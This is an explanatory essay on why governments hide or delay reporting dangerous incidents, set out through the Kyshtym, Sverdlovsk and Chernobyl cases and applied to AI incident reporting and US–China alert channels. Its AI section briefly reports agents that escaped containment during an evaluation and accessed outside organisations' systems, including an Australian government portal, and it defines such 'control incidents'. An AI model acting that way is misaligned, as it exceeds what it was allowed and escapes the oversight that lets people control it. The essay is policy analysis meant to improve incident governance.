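# Why Governments Hide or Delay Reporting Dangerous AI Incidents

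## What governments weigh when something dangerous happens

When an accident threatens people in another country, the government of the country where it happened is often the first to know, and it has to decide whether to tell anyone else, how soon, and how much. Governments have repeatedly kept such accidents secret or reported them late. The Soviet Union did so after nuclear and biological accidents, China in the early weeks of two coronavirus epidemics, and Britain and Japan after reactor accidents. The same decision arose in 2026, when artificial intelligence (AI) systems that American companies were testing got into the computers of outside organisations, including a foreign government's.

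Suppose a health ministry learns that a hospital near the border has admitted nine patients with a pneumonia that the hospital's tests cannot identify. Under Britain's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, the office that deals with the World Health Organization (WHO) drafts a notice with disease experts, the health department approves it, and WHO should receive it within 24 hours of the assessment that the event requires one. Officials still have to make that assessment and approve the notice. If they report and the illness turns out to be ordinary influenza, other countries may cancel flights unnecessarily, but if they wait for the laboratory and the illness is new, the neighbouring country loses days in which it could have screened travellers. The facts will probably become clear too late for a warning to do the most good.

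### The reporting chain

Saying that a state hid an accident assumes that the state knew about it. Information about an accident passes from the operator of the plant, laboratory or computer system to a regulator, then to national leaders, and then to other states and the public. Anyone along the way can withhold it. A plant director who fears for his job may tell the ministry that a high reading was an instrument fault, and national leaders may then assure foreign governments, in good faith, that nothing has happened.

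Public health offers some direct evidence of this. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* surveyed field epidemiologists, who investigate outbreaks on the spot. Thirty of them, or 53.6%, said that having sufficient authority to report made a large difference. Respondents also described intermediary officials who block reports before they reach the national level, and thought that a strong norm of reporting can encourage staff to bypass them. The sample is small, and opinions about what helps are weaker evidence than records of what happened. Still, the obstruction respondents describe occurs between local staff and the national government, where a foreign government has little chance of seeing it.

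With AI, reporting often fails earlier, between the company that runs the system and its own government. Lee and Hedlin's October 2026 commentary, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, notes that no US federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Washington might be willing to warn Beijing but have no information to pass on. China's government has wide authority over its technology companies, but the Cyberspace Administration, the industry and science ministries and several other bodies share oversight, so a report could reach one office and go no further.

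Smaller AI powers have the same gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that ten of its twenty jurisdictions had no duty of their own to report serious AI incidents. The ten include France and Germany because their duties come from European Union law. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) recounts that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a senior Pentagon official in charge of designing a disclosure process. The task force is not a regulator, though, and Lee and Hedlin note that its recommendations would need enforceable measures to support them. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

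### Not knowing, choosing not to know, delaying and lying

A government's silence about an incident can come from four different kinds of conduct, which look much the same from abroad. Telling them apart requires finding out what officials knew, or could have known, at the time.

The most innocent reason a government fails to warn its neighbours about an incident is that its companies have not noticed it, so the government does not know either. Automated monitoring of AI systems misses a lot. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Some signals are also spread across cloud providers, partner companies and application makers, so nobody has enough of them to recognise an incident.

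Strategic ignorance means choosing not to find something out because the knowledge would oblige people to act or harm their interests. A ministry might not order a test, or a company might keep its logs for only a week. This is hard to prove because it is meant to ensure that no document records the knowledge. Reporting deadlines can encourage it. WHO's 24-hour limit starts when a state has assessed an event, so a ministry that is slow to assess can report late without missing the legal deadline. The rules do require states to make the assessment, but outsiders can rarely tell whether it was slow because the ministry stalled or because the event was difficult to assess.

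Delayed reporting means telling those at risk later than the available facts allowed, whatever the motive. Officials who wait in good faith for a confirmatory result have still delayed if they had enough evidence for a warning on the first evening. Delay is the conduct reasonable people will disagree about most, because someone has to judge afterwards how much evidence was enough.

Officials lie when they deny what they know or falsify the record. Lying is the easiest form of concealment to condemn and, once documents come out, the easiest to prove. Concealment also includes withholding information, so a delay that officials never intend to end is concealment even if nobody says anything false.

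One accident can involve all four. A local manager avoids taking measurements, and the national government hears nothing at first. When it does find out, it waits, and eventually a spokesman denies what the ministry already knows. These problems need different remedies. Better instruments can't stop a government from lying. Harsh penalties for lying don't help when the government never found out, and they may make matters worse if they teach people lower down to stop looking.

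### Reasons for silence and reasons for telling

Officials who do know have reasons to keep quiet:

- Prestige suffers when a technology that a government has held up as proof of its competence fails in view of other countries.
- Officials fear panic, which can do damage of its own; He (2023), in *Reporting Infectious Diseases Truthfully to Reduce Public Psychological Panic*, counts harm to mental health and rushes on household goods among the costs a country weighs before it reports an outbreak.
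- Domestic blame costs people their posts, as the White House's cyber director found in 2026, when Trump replaced him or her amid the growing technology outages that WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) describes.
- Other states may answer a report with reporting sanctions, meaning losses they impose because the state reported, such as trade bans, travel bans or export controls.
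- A state may worry about its race position, its standing against rivals in developing a technology, if admitting a failure means slowing down while they carry on.
- Explaining what went wrong may mean explaining what the facility or the AI model was for, which can expose a secret capability or the breach of a treaty.

Fear of sanctions for reporting is the motive for concealment that international rules have tried longest to reduce. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* traces the effort to the first international sanitary conference, which dealt with cholera in 1851, and to the bargain that grew out of it, under which states would notify one another of disease and in return limit the health measures that harm trade. The bargain has never removed the fear. *Bringing together emerging and endemic zoonoses surveillance*, a paper on diseases that pass from animals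 to people, warns that inaccurate reports can also bring unwarranted sanctions on countries whose surveillance is too weak to disprove them.

AI has no such bargain, and the government that should be told of an incident may also be the reporting state's main competitor. The US tightened its export controls to restrict remote access to advanced American chips just before Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent left for talks with China on the risks of advanced AI in November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). A Chinese official who reported an incident would be informing the government that sets those controls, although the rule did not punish reporting. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that when Trump agreed to an AI alert system with Xi Jinping in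 September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership.

Governments have four main reasons to report a dangerous incident, and the most tangible is help. Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, weigh the trade and travel restrictions that a report can provoke against the vaccines and other medical assistance it can bring. Containment is a reason even for a government that expects no help, because once an accident has crossed the border, only the neighbours can act on their side of it. In the preamble to the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (copy from the Bulgarian nuclear regulator, BNRA), states gave minimising the consequences across borders as their purpose.

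A government that has reported bad news promptly is more likely to be believed later when it says that the danger is over, or that what looked like an attack was an accident. Bessent gave a related reason for talking to China about AI, to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

Finally, a government may disclose an accident because the penalty for a cover-up would be worse than the penalty for the accident itself. This threat is weak where outsiders can see very little, because they are unlikely to discover a cover-up. In public health, discovery is fairly likely. According to the paper on animal-borne disease, unofficial reports had prompted most of WHO's recent outbreak investigations, and WHO may start a response without waiting for official notice from the country concerned.

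Economists have built formal models of this decision, usually treating the state as a single decision-maker. But reports pass through a chain of people, and those who benefit from reporting are not the same as those it harms. Reporting can bring vaccines and foreign experts, which help the country but do little for a plant director who could lose his job as soon as he reports the incident. If he stays silent, the incident can go unreported before any minister has considered what to do.

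### Dangerous AI events and the first hours

A dangerous AI event, or AI incident, is one in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, including harm outside the country where it was built or is run. Near misses count because a failure that did no damage in one company's test can recur in another company's product. Much of the law on AI incidents is narrower and applies only after harm has happened.

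Recent examples involve AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes how OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation in July 2026 and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI agent also accessed non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. An Australian government review found that the agent accessed no sensitive personal data, so it is arguable whether the incident came close enough to serious harm to count, though it did cross a border. In October three US agencies published a name for such events, "control incidents". Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* explains the term as significant actions by highly capable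 agents that breach the limits on their task or on human oversight without any instruction from an operator or an attacker.

Which of these events should set off an international alarm? Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose a flowchart of eight criteria that sorts incidents into those that need international coordination, those that warrant an alert or some support, and those that need no international response. Three kinds go straight to the top before anyone has confirmed harm:

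- an AI system helps someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- someone steals a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained system;
- the developer loses control of the model.

The precedent is WHO's list of diseases that a state must always report, on which a single case of smallpox is enough.

Gomez and colleagues applied the flowchart to ten incidents and classified five as needing international coordination, including a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used AI. They excluded a case of military AI targeting because their proposal follows the exclusions in existing rules, which often leave out military systems. This is a large gap, because governments have a strong motive to keep weapons programmes secret, and an accident in a military AI project would be among the hardest for other states to learn about.

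The argument for warning within hours rests on three conditions that Gomez and colleagues set out: the window for intervening is narrow, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the path to the harm and the harm itself. Stolen weights fit well because nobody can recall them once they leave the developer's control, and a thief can copy them again, so a warning is most useful before the copies spread. An agent loose on foreign servers also fits. It may keep working until someone there revokes its access, but the people who can do that may not know it is there, and the company that does know has no authority over their machines.

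Many AI harms accumulate through small incidents or develop gradually. At its peak, the chatbot Grok produced roughly 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, each of which would rate low on a severity scale. Psychological harm from long conversations with AI systems has no moment of onset. An emergency call to a foreign government would add little in such cases. Gomez and colleagues propose that authorities watch for abnormal changes in the rate of these harms.

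### The duties to notify

States have accepted two main duties to warn one another of broadly similar accidents. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, covers radioactive releases that cross a state's borders. The state must "forthwith" notify the states that are or may be affected, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The International Health Regulations of 2005 require a state to assess events on its territory and to notify WHO of any that may be a public health emergency of international concern, within 24 hours of the assessment.

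Article 2 of the nuclear convention requires states to report "forthwith" (United Nations, 1986), and Article 6 of the International Health Regulations, reproduced by the Council of the EU, requires them to report within 24 hours. Both duties have a low notification threshold, the severity or type of event at which a duty to report begins. The possibility of international harm is enough, so once the officials with nine unexplained cases of pneumonia had judged the event notifiable, they could not lawfully wait for laboratory certainty before reporting it. The nuclear convention has wide coverage, with 136 parties according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*, but the IAEA explains that reporting is mandatory only for the facilities and activities the convention lists. States may choose whether to report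 other nuclear accidents.

At the end of November 2026, no treaty placed a comparable general duty on states for AI incidents. European Union law requires companies, rather than states, to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models they develop to an EU office. The broadest recent statement by governments is a text that nine heads of state and government and nine companies signed on 9 November, published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) and by the Élysée as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information on serious incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Neither the United States nor China signed. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* calls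 the text non-binding and quotes Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law scholar at the University of Ottawa, who does not object to its contents but expects it to fail unless regulators follow it up.

The United States and China, the two countries with the most at stake, agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. In November, Bessent described it as a direct line for alerting each other to serious incidents. After the two leaders met again that month, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. WGCU reported that by 20 November neither their content nor a date for negotiating them was public.

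## Kyshtym and Sverdlovsk, two accidents in secret weapons programmes

In 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a Soviet plutonium plant near the town of Kyshtym, and in 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government acknowledged the first accident after almost 32 years, and Russia's president acknowledged the second after 13. There is little sign that either release hurt anyone abroad or that neighbouring countries needed a warning. Both sites were used for secret military work, and officials could not explain either accident honestly without revealing some of it.

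### Mayak, 29 September 1957

The plant, Mayak, produced the plutonium for the first Soviet atomic bomb. Soviet maps left out the closed city beside the plant, so the accident is named after Kyshtym, the nearest town they showed.

Extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel leaves a liquid so radioactive that it heats itself. Mayak stored this waste in cooled steel tanks about 8 metres underground. The cooling of one tank failed and, according to Thomas Rabl's 2012 account for the Environment & Society Portal, nobody noticed. The waste dried out, and at about 350 degrees Celsius the residue, mostly ammonium nitrate and acetates, exploded. The explosion, which was chemical rather than nuclear, had the force of at least 70 tons of TNT and burst the 160-ton concrete cover.

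The tank released about 20 million curies of radioactivity. Most of it fell close to the plant, but the wind carried roughly 2 million curies off the site and more than 300 kilometres to the north-east, across a region where some 270,000 people lived. Estimates of the contaminated area range from 800 to 20,000 square kilometres, depending on the threshold used for contamination.

More than 10,000 people eventually had to leave. Just under 1,000 people from the three villages with the highest average dose left 7 to 17 days after the explosion. By then they had received about 520 millisieverts each, some 260 times what a person gets from natural sources in a year. The 458 people of Russkaya Karabolka stayed for 250 days and received 440 millisieverts each, and people in the last villages waited nearly two years to leave. Officials ordered peasants to slaughter their animals, bury their crops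 and plough up their fields, and Rabl writes that no official statement explained any of it. The regional press speculated that the strange colours in the sky on the evening of the explosion were polar lights.

The death toll is disputed. A history of Mayak from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the US Defense Department, records no immediate casualties. Later deaths are harder to count because a cancer caused by radiation usually looks like any other. Epidemiologists have attributed 49 to 55 cancer deaths to radiation among people living along the Techa, the river into which Mayak dumped waste. But 98% of the releases into the river came before the explosion, and the estimate excludes the airborne plume, so it is not a death toll for the explosion, though it is often cited as one.

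Soviet leaders heard about the accident. Efim Slavsky, the minister responsible for the plant, told the Communist Party's Central Committee that an investigating commission blamed the head of the radiochemical works and its chief engineer. Mayak's director lost his post. So the people who decided to tell nobody else knew what had happened.

### How the explosion became known abroad

Rumours reached the West within months. *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster* (Soran and Stillman, 1982) traces them to a Copenhagen newspaper that reported a "catastrophic accident" in April 1958, though it linked the event to nuclear weapons tests. The following year, an Austrian newspaper described an accident at a Soviet atomic plant, but neither report had much effect.

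In 1976 Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet geneticist living in exile in Britain, wrote in the magazine *New Scientist* that buried nuclear waste had exploded in the Urals, killing hundreds of people. Members of the Western nuclear industry derided the story, and American officials doubted that waste could explode in this way. In January 1978 Dale Myers, under secretary of the US Energy Department, told a congressman that the department's safety analysts could not conceive of a credible accident in which radioactive waste exploded. In a 1979 review in *Science*, William Stratton and colleagues called a tank explosion "most improbable", according to Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019).

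Lev Tumerman, a Soviet scientist who had emigrated to Israel, soon supported Medvedev's account by describing a drive between Chelyabinsk and Sverdlovsk in 1960. A road sign had told motorists to cross the next 20 or 30 kilometres at top speed without stopping. On both sides of the road he saw no villages, herds or crops, only the chimneys of destroyed houses. Tumerman distinguished what he had seen from what local people had told him. They spoke of an explosion at a military nuclear plant, he said, but none of them knew what kind.

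The better evidence was in Soviet scientific journals. Medvedev reasoned that Soviet ecologists would take the chance to study a large contaminated area, even if they could not say how it had become contaminated. He read their published work on radioactivity in lakes, plants and animals, and inferred from the species they mentioned where the research must have taken place. Researchers at Oak Ridge, a US government laboratory in Tennessee, did the same with more than 150 Soviet articles, none of which mentioned an accident. *Analysis of the 1957-1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach, 1980) concluded that fission waste had escaped into the air in Chelyabinsk Province during the winter of 1957 to 1958, a date that was wrong by a few months. It placed the release within 50 kilometres of the town of Kasli, in a passage quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *USSR nuclear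 accident 'confirmed'*.

In 1982 Soran and Stillman, at Los Alamos, another government laboratory, accepted that the land was contaminated but still rejected a waste accident as the cause. They blamed years of careless operation, in which reactor cooling water ran into the Techa, acid fumes killed the vegetation and, they supposed, the plant poured liquid waste into a dry lake bed. They based this on Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington State, because they believed Soviet engineers had copied it. But Mayak had used an acetate process that Western plants never adopted, and acetates were part of what exploded. In one passage, Soran and Stillman came close to the truth, allowing that ammonium nitrate and a solvent might have exploded in a dried-out waste pond.

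In June 1989 the Soviet Union admitted for the first time that a waste tank had exploded in 1957, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*. Deseret News' *USSR admits '57 N-blast at weapons plant* reported that Tass, the official news agency, described a contaminated trail 65 miles long and said nobody had been killed.

### Why the CIA kept quiet

The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had been collecting reports of the accident since the 1950s. An American citizens' group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, obtained some of them in November 1977 through a Freedom of Information Act request. The group accused the agency of keeping its knowledge secret for nearly 20 years, NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster* reported.

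How much the agency knew is less clear than the accusation implies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian nuclear power in the United States, gathered the released papers for its commissioners in 1978, and its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* reproduces them. The earliest report in the file dates from May 1958. Another, from March 1959, describes an "unspecified" accident at an atomic plant in the winter of 1957, after which food shops in Kamensk-Uralsky closed for two days. A few leading citizens there wore small radiation counters, which angered the ordinary people who could not get them. In a report of February 1961, an informant said that the authorities had burned down contaminated villages and let the inhabitants take only the clothes they were wearing. He also knew of an explosion at the plant, but placed it in March 1958 and could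 not tell whether it was nuclear or chemical.

The CIA's released reports record that something serious had happened near Kyshtym, but they give the wrong date and no cause. They don't support Rabl's claim that informants and aerial photographs had given the agency a clear picture by 1960. The agency withheld other documents, however, which may have contained more.

The CIA's stated reason for secrecy was the protection of its sources. Its information and privacy coordinator, Gene Wilson, released 14 items, 11 of them with deletions, and withheld 15 more. For each of the 15 he cited an exemption that covers the CIA director's legal duty to protect intelligence sources and methods. The concern was reasonable. The 1961 informant had learned part of his story from a friend who had worked in the Kyshtym area in 1953 and 1954, and Soviet investigators could have used a detail like that to find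 them both. But the exemption also covers the names and duties of CIA staff, and an agency can cite it whatever its real motive. The exemption also does not explain why the CIA never published a short statement of its own without the identifying details.

Critics suspected that the agency was protecting the American nuclear industry. Rabl holds that it withheld the documents to protect the industry's image and to avoid questions about Hanford, where the US government stored similar waste, but he cites no document for the motive. The closest to such a document is the CIA's *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), a memo to the agency's director. A panel of advisers had suggested publishing an unclassified account of the accident. The memo advises against it because, given the intense US debate over nuclear power and waste storage, the agency might "get caught in the middle". It adds that nobody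 was pressing the agency to release anything.

The memo is good evidence that domestic nuclear politics affected the decision in 1978, but weak evidence that the CIA set out to shield the industry. The panel wanted to publish to correct "greatly exaggerated" stories, so its account would probably have reassured the public about nuclear waste. The memo itself called a massive explosion in a waste store "a scientifically incredible event". An agency trying to help the industry therefore had a reason to publish, yet the memo favoured staying out of the argument. It also doesn't explain why the CIA said nothing in 1959, when the debate over waste had hardly begun. Oak Ridge, a laboratory of the same government, published the strongest confirmation of Medvedev's claim.

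On this evidence, source protection probably best explains the CIA's silence in the early years, and a wish to avoid controversy explains its conduct in 1978. Neither motive required a plot, because the CIA could keep the secret by doing nothing, and no one outside it knew enough to ask until Medvedev wrote his article.

Publishing the CIA's reports sooner might not have taught American waste engineers much, either. Myers told the congressman that his department had known of the accident for some time before the reports became public and had reviewed them carefully. It had still found no basis for blaming stored waste. The engineers did not know the cause, and only the Soviet government could tell them.

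### Sverdlovsk, April 1979

On 4 April 1979, people in the south of Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million, began to fall ill with fever, coughing and difficulty breathing. Those who died usually did so about three days after falling ill. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) documents 66 deaths and 11 survivors.

Laboratory tests confirmed anthrax on 11 April. Anthrax mainly infects grazing animals, and people usually catch it through the skin from sick animals or, more rarely, by eating contaminated meat. Health officials assumed that the outbreak had spread in these ways. Medical teams disinfected patients' kitchens and took samples of meat. Posters warned against buying uninspected meat, and guards at highway checkpoints burned what they confiscated. Officials also gave antibiotics to patients' households, and from mid-April they offered a vaccine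 to 59,000 people, about 80% of whom received at least one dose.

According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the military told nobody the nature of the outbreak, not even the local health authorities, who might have saved more lives if they had known. The incubation periods support the claim that more lives could have been saved. Meselson and colleagues calculated that the victims had all breathed in the spores on Monday 2 April, that they most commonly fell ill 9 or 10 days later, and that one person who died had stayed well for 43 days. Many victims were therefore still healthy a week after the release. If doctors had known that spores had blown south from the laboratory, they could have given antibiotics to everyone who lived or worked in their path, instead of waiting for someone in each household to fall ill.

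News of the epidemic reached the Western press early in 1980. Later that year, Soviet medical, veterinary and legal journals published an official explanation that people had eaten meat from livestock infected with anthrax south of the city. Much of this cover story was true, which gave Moscow plausible deniability. Anthrax had been present in the region's animals since before the 1917 revolution, and sheep and cattle had died of it in April 1979. When two Soviet doctors presented the case in the United States in 1988, they described 96 patients, 79 with intestinal anthrax and 17 with skin infections. Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and the colleagues who heard them found the account plausible but short of evidence.

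### How the victims' addresses gave the source away

The first strong evidence against the meat story came from Russian pathologists who had performed autopsies during the epidemic. Their findings, summarised in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993), indicated that the dead had inhaled the spores, but did not show where the spores had come from.

Meselson and colleagues went to the city in 1992 and 1993 to find the source. Local medical officials told them that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records. But the Russian government had used KGB files to compile a list of 68 of the dead so that it could compensate their families, and the team obtained a copy. They checked the names against gravestones, autopsy notes and hospital lists, and interviewed relatives and survivors to learn where each person had been in early April.

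Investigators knew where 66 patients lived and worked, and mapped where each had probably spent the day. Fifty-seven of these locations were in a strip about 4 kilometres long, running south from a military microbiology facility called Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Three more patients lived in the strip but worked elsewhere.

Five of the patients who neither lived nor regularly worked in that part of the city helped to fix the date of exposure. They had been attending classes for military reservists at an army base inside the strip. The classes began on Monday 2 April, as one family's diary notes confirmed, and the men went home each evening, so they must have inhaled the spores during the daytime that week.

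The team then checked the wind readings that the city's airport had taken every three hours. Between the start of the classes and the first illnesses, the wind had blown along the strip only on 2 April, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. For the rest of the month, it blew from that direction in fewer than 2% of the readings. Livestock had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

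The meat story depended on animals falling ill before people, and the Soviet doctors had said that the livestock outbreak began in late March. Meselson and colleagues found papers mentioning a sheep slaughtered on 28 March and another that died on 3 April. But the earliest deaths with a documented anthrax diagnosis were those of two sheep on 5 April, three days after the wind blew from Compound 19.

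A Russian official had reasonably objected that if the spores came from Compound 19, far more people should have fallen ill close to it than further away. The team answered with a standard model of how a plume disperses. A person in the middle of the plume 3 kilometres downwind would have inhaled a fortieth of the dose at 300 metres. But the plume was about ten times as wide by then, so the total dose across its width had fallen only to a quarter, and many more people were in its path.

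The amount released may have been tiny. Roughly 2% of the workers fell ill at one workshop about 2.8 kilometres from the compound. If people differ widely in their resistance, an average of nine inhaled spores each could produce that rate, and a release of a few milligrams would be enough. If everyone is equally resistant, the estimate rises to nearly a gram.

### Why Moscow could not simply admit the leak

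The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective purpose. The convention allows research on an anthrax vaccine, and officials at the facility said in the early 1990s that they had been doing such research in 1979. In principle, then, Moscow could have admitted a leak while denying that it had violated the convention.

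That defence would have been hard to keep up. Other governments would have asked why a vaccine laboratory was producing anthrax as a fine aerosol, how much it held and whether they could inspect it. Honest answers would have exposed a weapons programme that, according to Infection Control Today's *TGen NAU study generates Soviet anthrax pathogen genome autopsy specimens*, the Soviet Union had secretly maintained and expanded for decades. The meat story let officials discuss the deaths without mentioning Compound 19.

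Boris Yeltsin, who was the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region during the epidemic, abandoned the story once he was president of Russia. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted him as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". He gave no details, and the chairman of the disarmament committee he had created soon cast doubt on the statement. The 1994 study established where and when the release happened, but noted that it was still not known what the laboratory had been doing or what had gone wrong.

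### When an accident exposes a weapons programme

The political damage from admitting an ordinary industrial accident tends to grow with the harm it caused. A government can report small accidents with little consequence, and it cannot hide the largest because everyone can see them. In a secret weapons programme, admitting even a small accident can be damaging. At Sverdlovsk, less than a gram of spores was enough to raise the question of whether the Soviet Union had breached a treaty, and it would have done so even if nobody had died. A notification threshold based on harm does little in such a case, because the government's reason for silence does not depend on how many people were hurt. The same would be true of an accident in a military AI project.

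Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can act on a warning. The doctors in Sverdlovsk had no authority over Compound 19 and apparently didn't know what it did. When American nuclear safety officials visited the Soviet Union in 1978, they showed their hosts a newspaper article about the accident in the Urals. The hosts said they knew nothing about it and that their agencies dealt only with peaceful power plants. They may have been lying, but a different ministry ran Mayak, so they may equally have been telling the truth. In that case, the people responsible for the safety of Soviet power reactors had never learned of what was then the country's worst nuclear accident.

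A rival government may not reveal an accident either. The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union over Sverdlovsk within a year but said nothing officially about Kyshtym for two decades. It had ended its own biological weapons programme in 1969, so an accusation about anthrax raised no awkward questions at home. Discussing Kyshtym could have drawn attention to Hanford, where the United States was still storing plutonium waste. This may explain the difference, but two cases cannot prove it, and Washington had another reason to speak about Sverdlovsk because it suspected a treaty breach. The accusation did not settle the matter. Soviet and later Russian officials went on blaming meat or natural causes for ten years, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax probe points to military lab*, and outside scientists could not disprove this until Russia let them in to go door to door and read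 the gravestones.

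## Chernobyl, 1986

At 1:23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during an electrical test. Radioactive dust reached Sweden before the Soviet government had told anyone abroad. The government published its first notice, a short one, on the evening of Monday 28 April.

Historians can follow what officials knew almost hour by hour because Soviet and Ukrainian documents became public after 1991, but gaps remain. The New Daily (2026) reports that many KGB files are in Moscow, where only a few Russian agencies can read them, so researchers have turned to East German secret police files as a partial substitute.

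### The first 36 hours

By about half past three, it was clear that radiation at the plant was too high to measure. According to Zerkalo's *The Two Realities*, the staff found one dosimeter that could measure up to 1,000 roentgen an hour, and it hit its maximum and broke. Nobody woke the people of Pripyat, the town of more than 45,000 next to the plant.

The plant's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, gave Moscow a calmer account. In *From the Diary of Vitaly I Vorotnikov*, Vorotnikov, a member of the Politburo (the Communist Party's ruling committee), recorded hearing that day that an explosion had destroyed parts of the fourth block, the fire was out and the reactor had apparently escaped damage. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, heard this at once. He and his prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, sent a commission under Boris Shcherbina, a deputy prime minister.

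An urgent report to the party leadership, *Concerning the accident at unit Nº 4 of the Chernobyl AEhS* (1986), relayed a Health Ministry directorate's opinion that special measures, such as evacuating the town, were unnecessary. Higginbotham writes in *An Explosion Occurred in Power Unit No. 4* that some time after ten on the morning of the accident, Bryukhanov, the plant's director, signed an accident report that greatly understated the radiation around the plant.

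At eight in the evening the Ukrainian government secretly ordered preparations to evacuate Pripyat with 1,125 buses. According to Vorotnikov, Moscow learned during the night that the reactor was damaged after all and that radiation was rising sharply. The buses left on Sunday afternoon, about 36 hours after the explosion. They took 27,500 people to nearby districts, and about 20,000 more left by their own means, according to Ukrainian Health Ministry figures in *Some First-Priority Questions* (Serdyuk, 1986).

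### From the alarm in Sweden to Gorbachev's speech

On Monday morning, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a nuclear power station on Sweden's Baltic coast. The staff looked for a leak at their own plant and found none. Swedish experts then used the wind direction to trace the dust to the Soviet Union, some 900 miles away. According to an essay in *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020), a collection of declassified documents, the experts worked out almost everything that had happened.

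Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation, but Moscow at first responded with denials. According to *They didn’t want to believe that the irreparable had happened*, the Soviet Union admitted the accident only after Sweden threatened to take the matter to the IAEA.

The Politburo discussed the accident the same day. The record, available in English as the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986), complicates the story that Sweden forced the admission. Nobody mentioned Sweden. Gorbachev said "we must not delay" a statement, and four colleagues agreed. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, remarked that the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, wanted wording that would not cause panic.

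The leaders may therefore have decided to publish before they heard of the Swedish enquiries. But they already expected the accident to be discovered, which gave them a reason to disclose it. Swedish pressure probably affected the timing more than the decision. The leaders also learned from the enquiries how little they had been told through their own system. In July Gorbachev asked his officials why news of the radioactive cloud had come first from the Swedes.

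That evening the news agency TASS announced in a few sentences that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl. TASS did not say how much radiation had escaped or where it was going. The CIA learned of the accident that day, first from Sweden and then from the Soviet announcement.

Vorotnikov wrote in *Politburo Session Notes from the Diary of Vitaly I Vorotnikov* that by the Politburo's meeting on Tuesday the situation had become "catastrophic" and the reactor was "practically destroyed". The Politburo set up an operational group to manage the response. According to minutes translated by the National Security Archive (1992), the group approved three texts about the accident: one for the press, one for the leaders of some capitalist countries and one for the leaders of some socialist countries.

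Radioactive water from the plant reached Kyiv on 30 April. The next day the city's authorities held the May Day parade as usual, with children among the marchers.

Moscow then gradually became more open. On 9 May it offered information on the accident to the visiting head of the IAEA (IAEA, 1986), but the next day the Politburo refused a visit by Sweden's energy minister. On 11 May the scientist Yevgeny Velikhov admitted that a further catastrophe had been possible until that day (Los Angeles Times, *Nuclear Plant Crisis Is Over, Soviets Report*). Gorbachev first spoke about the accident in public on 14 May, in a televised address 18 days after the explosion. He and others said the government had released information as soon as it could confirm it.

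### Bad information and deliberate silence

That defence holds for most of the first day. Moscow was acting on reports that the reactor was intact, and it had no reason to warn Sweden about what it believed was a roof fire. Ryzhkov told the Politburo that Saturday's information had been "more or less calm" until Shcherbina's party reached the site.

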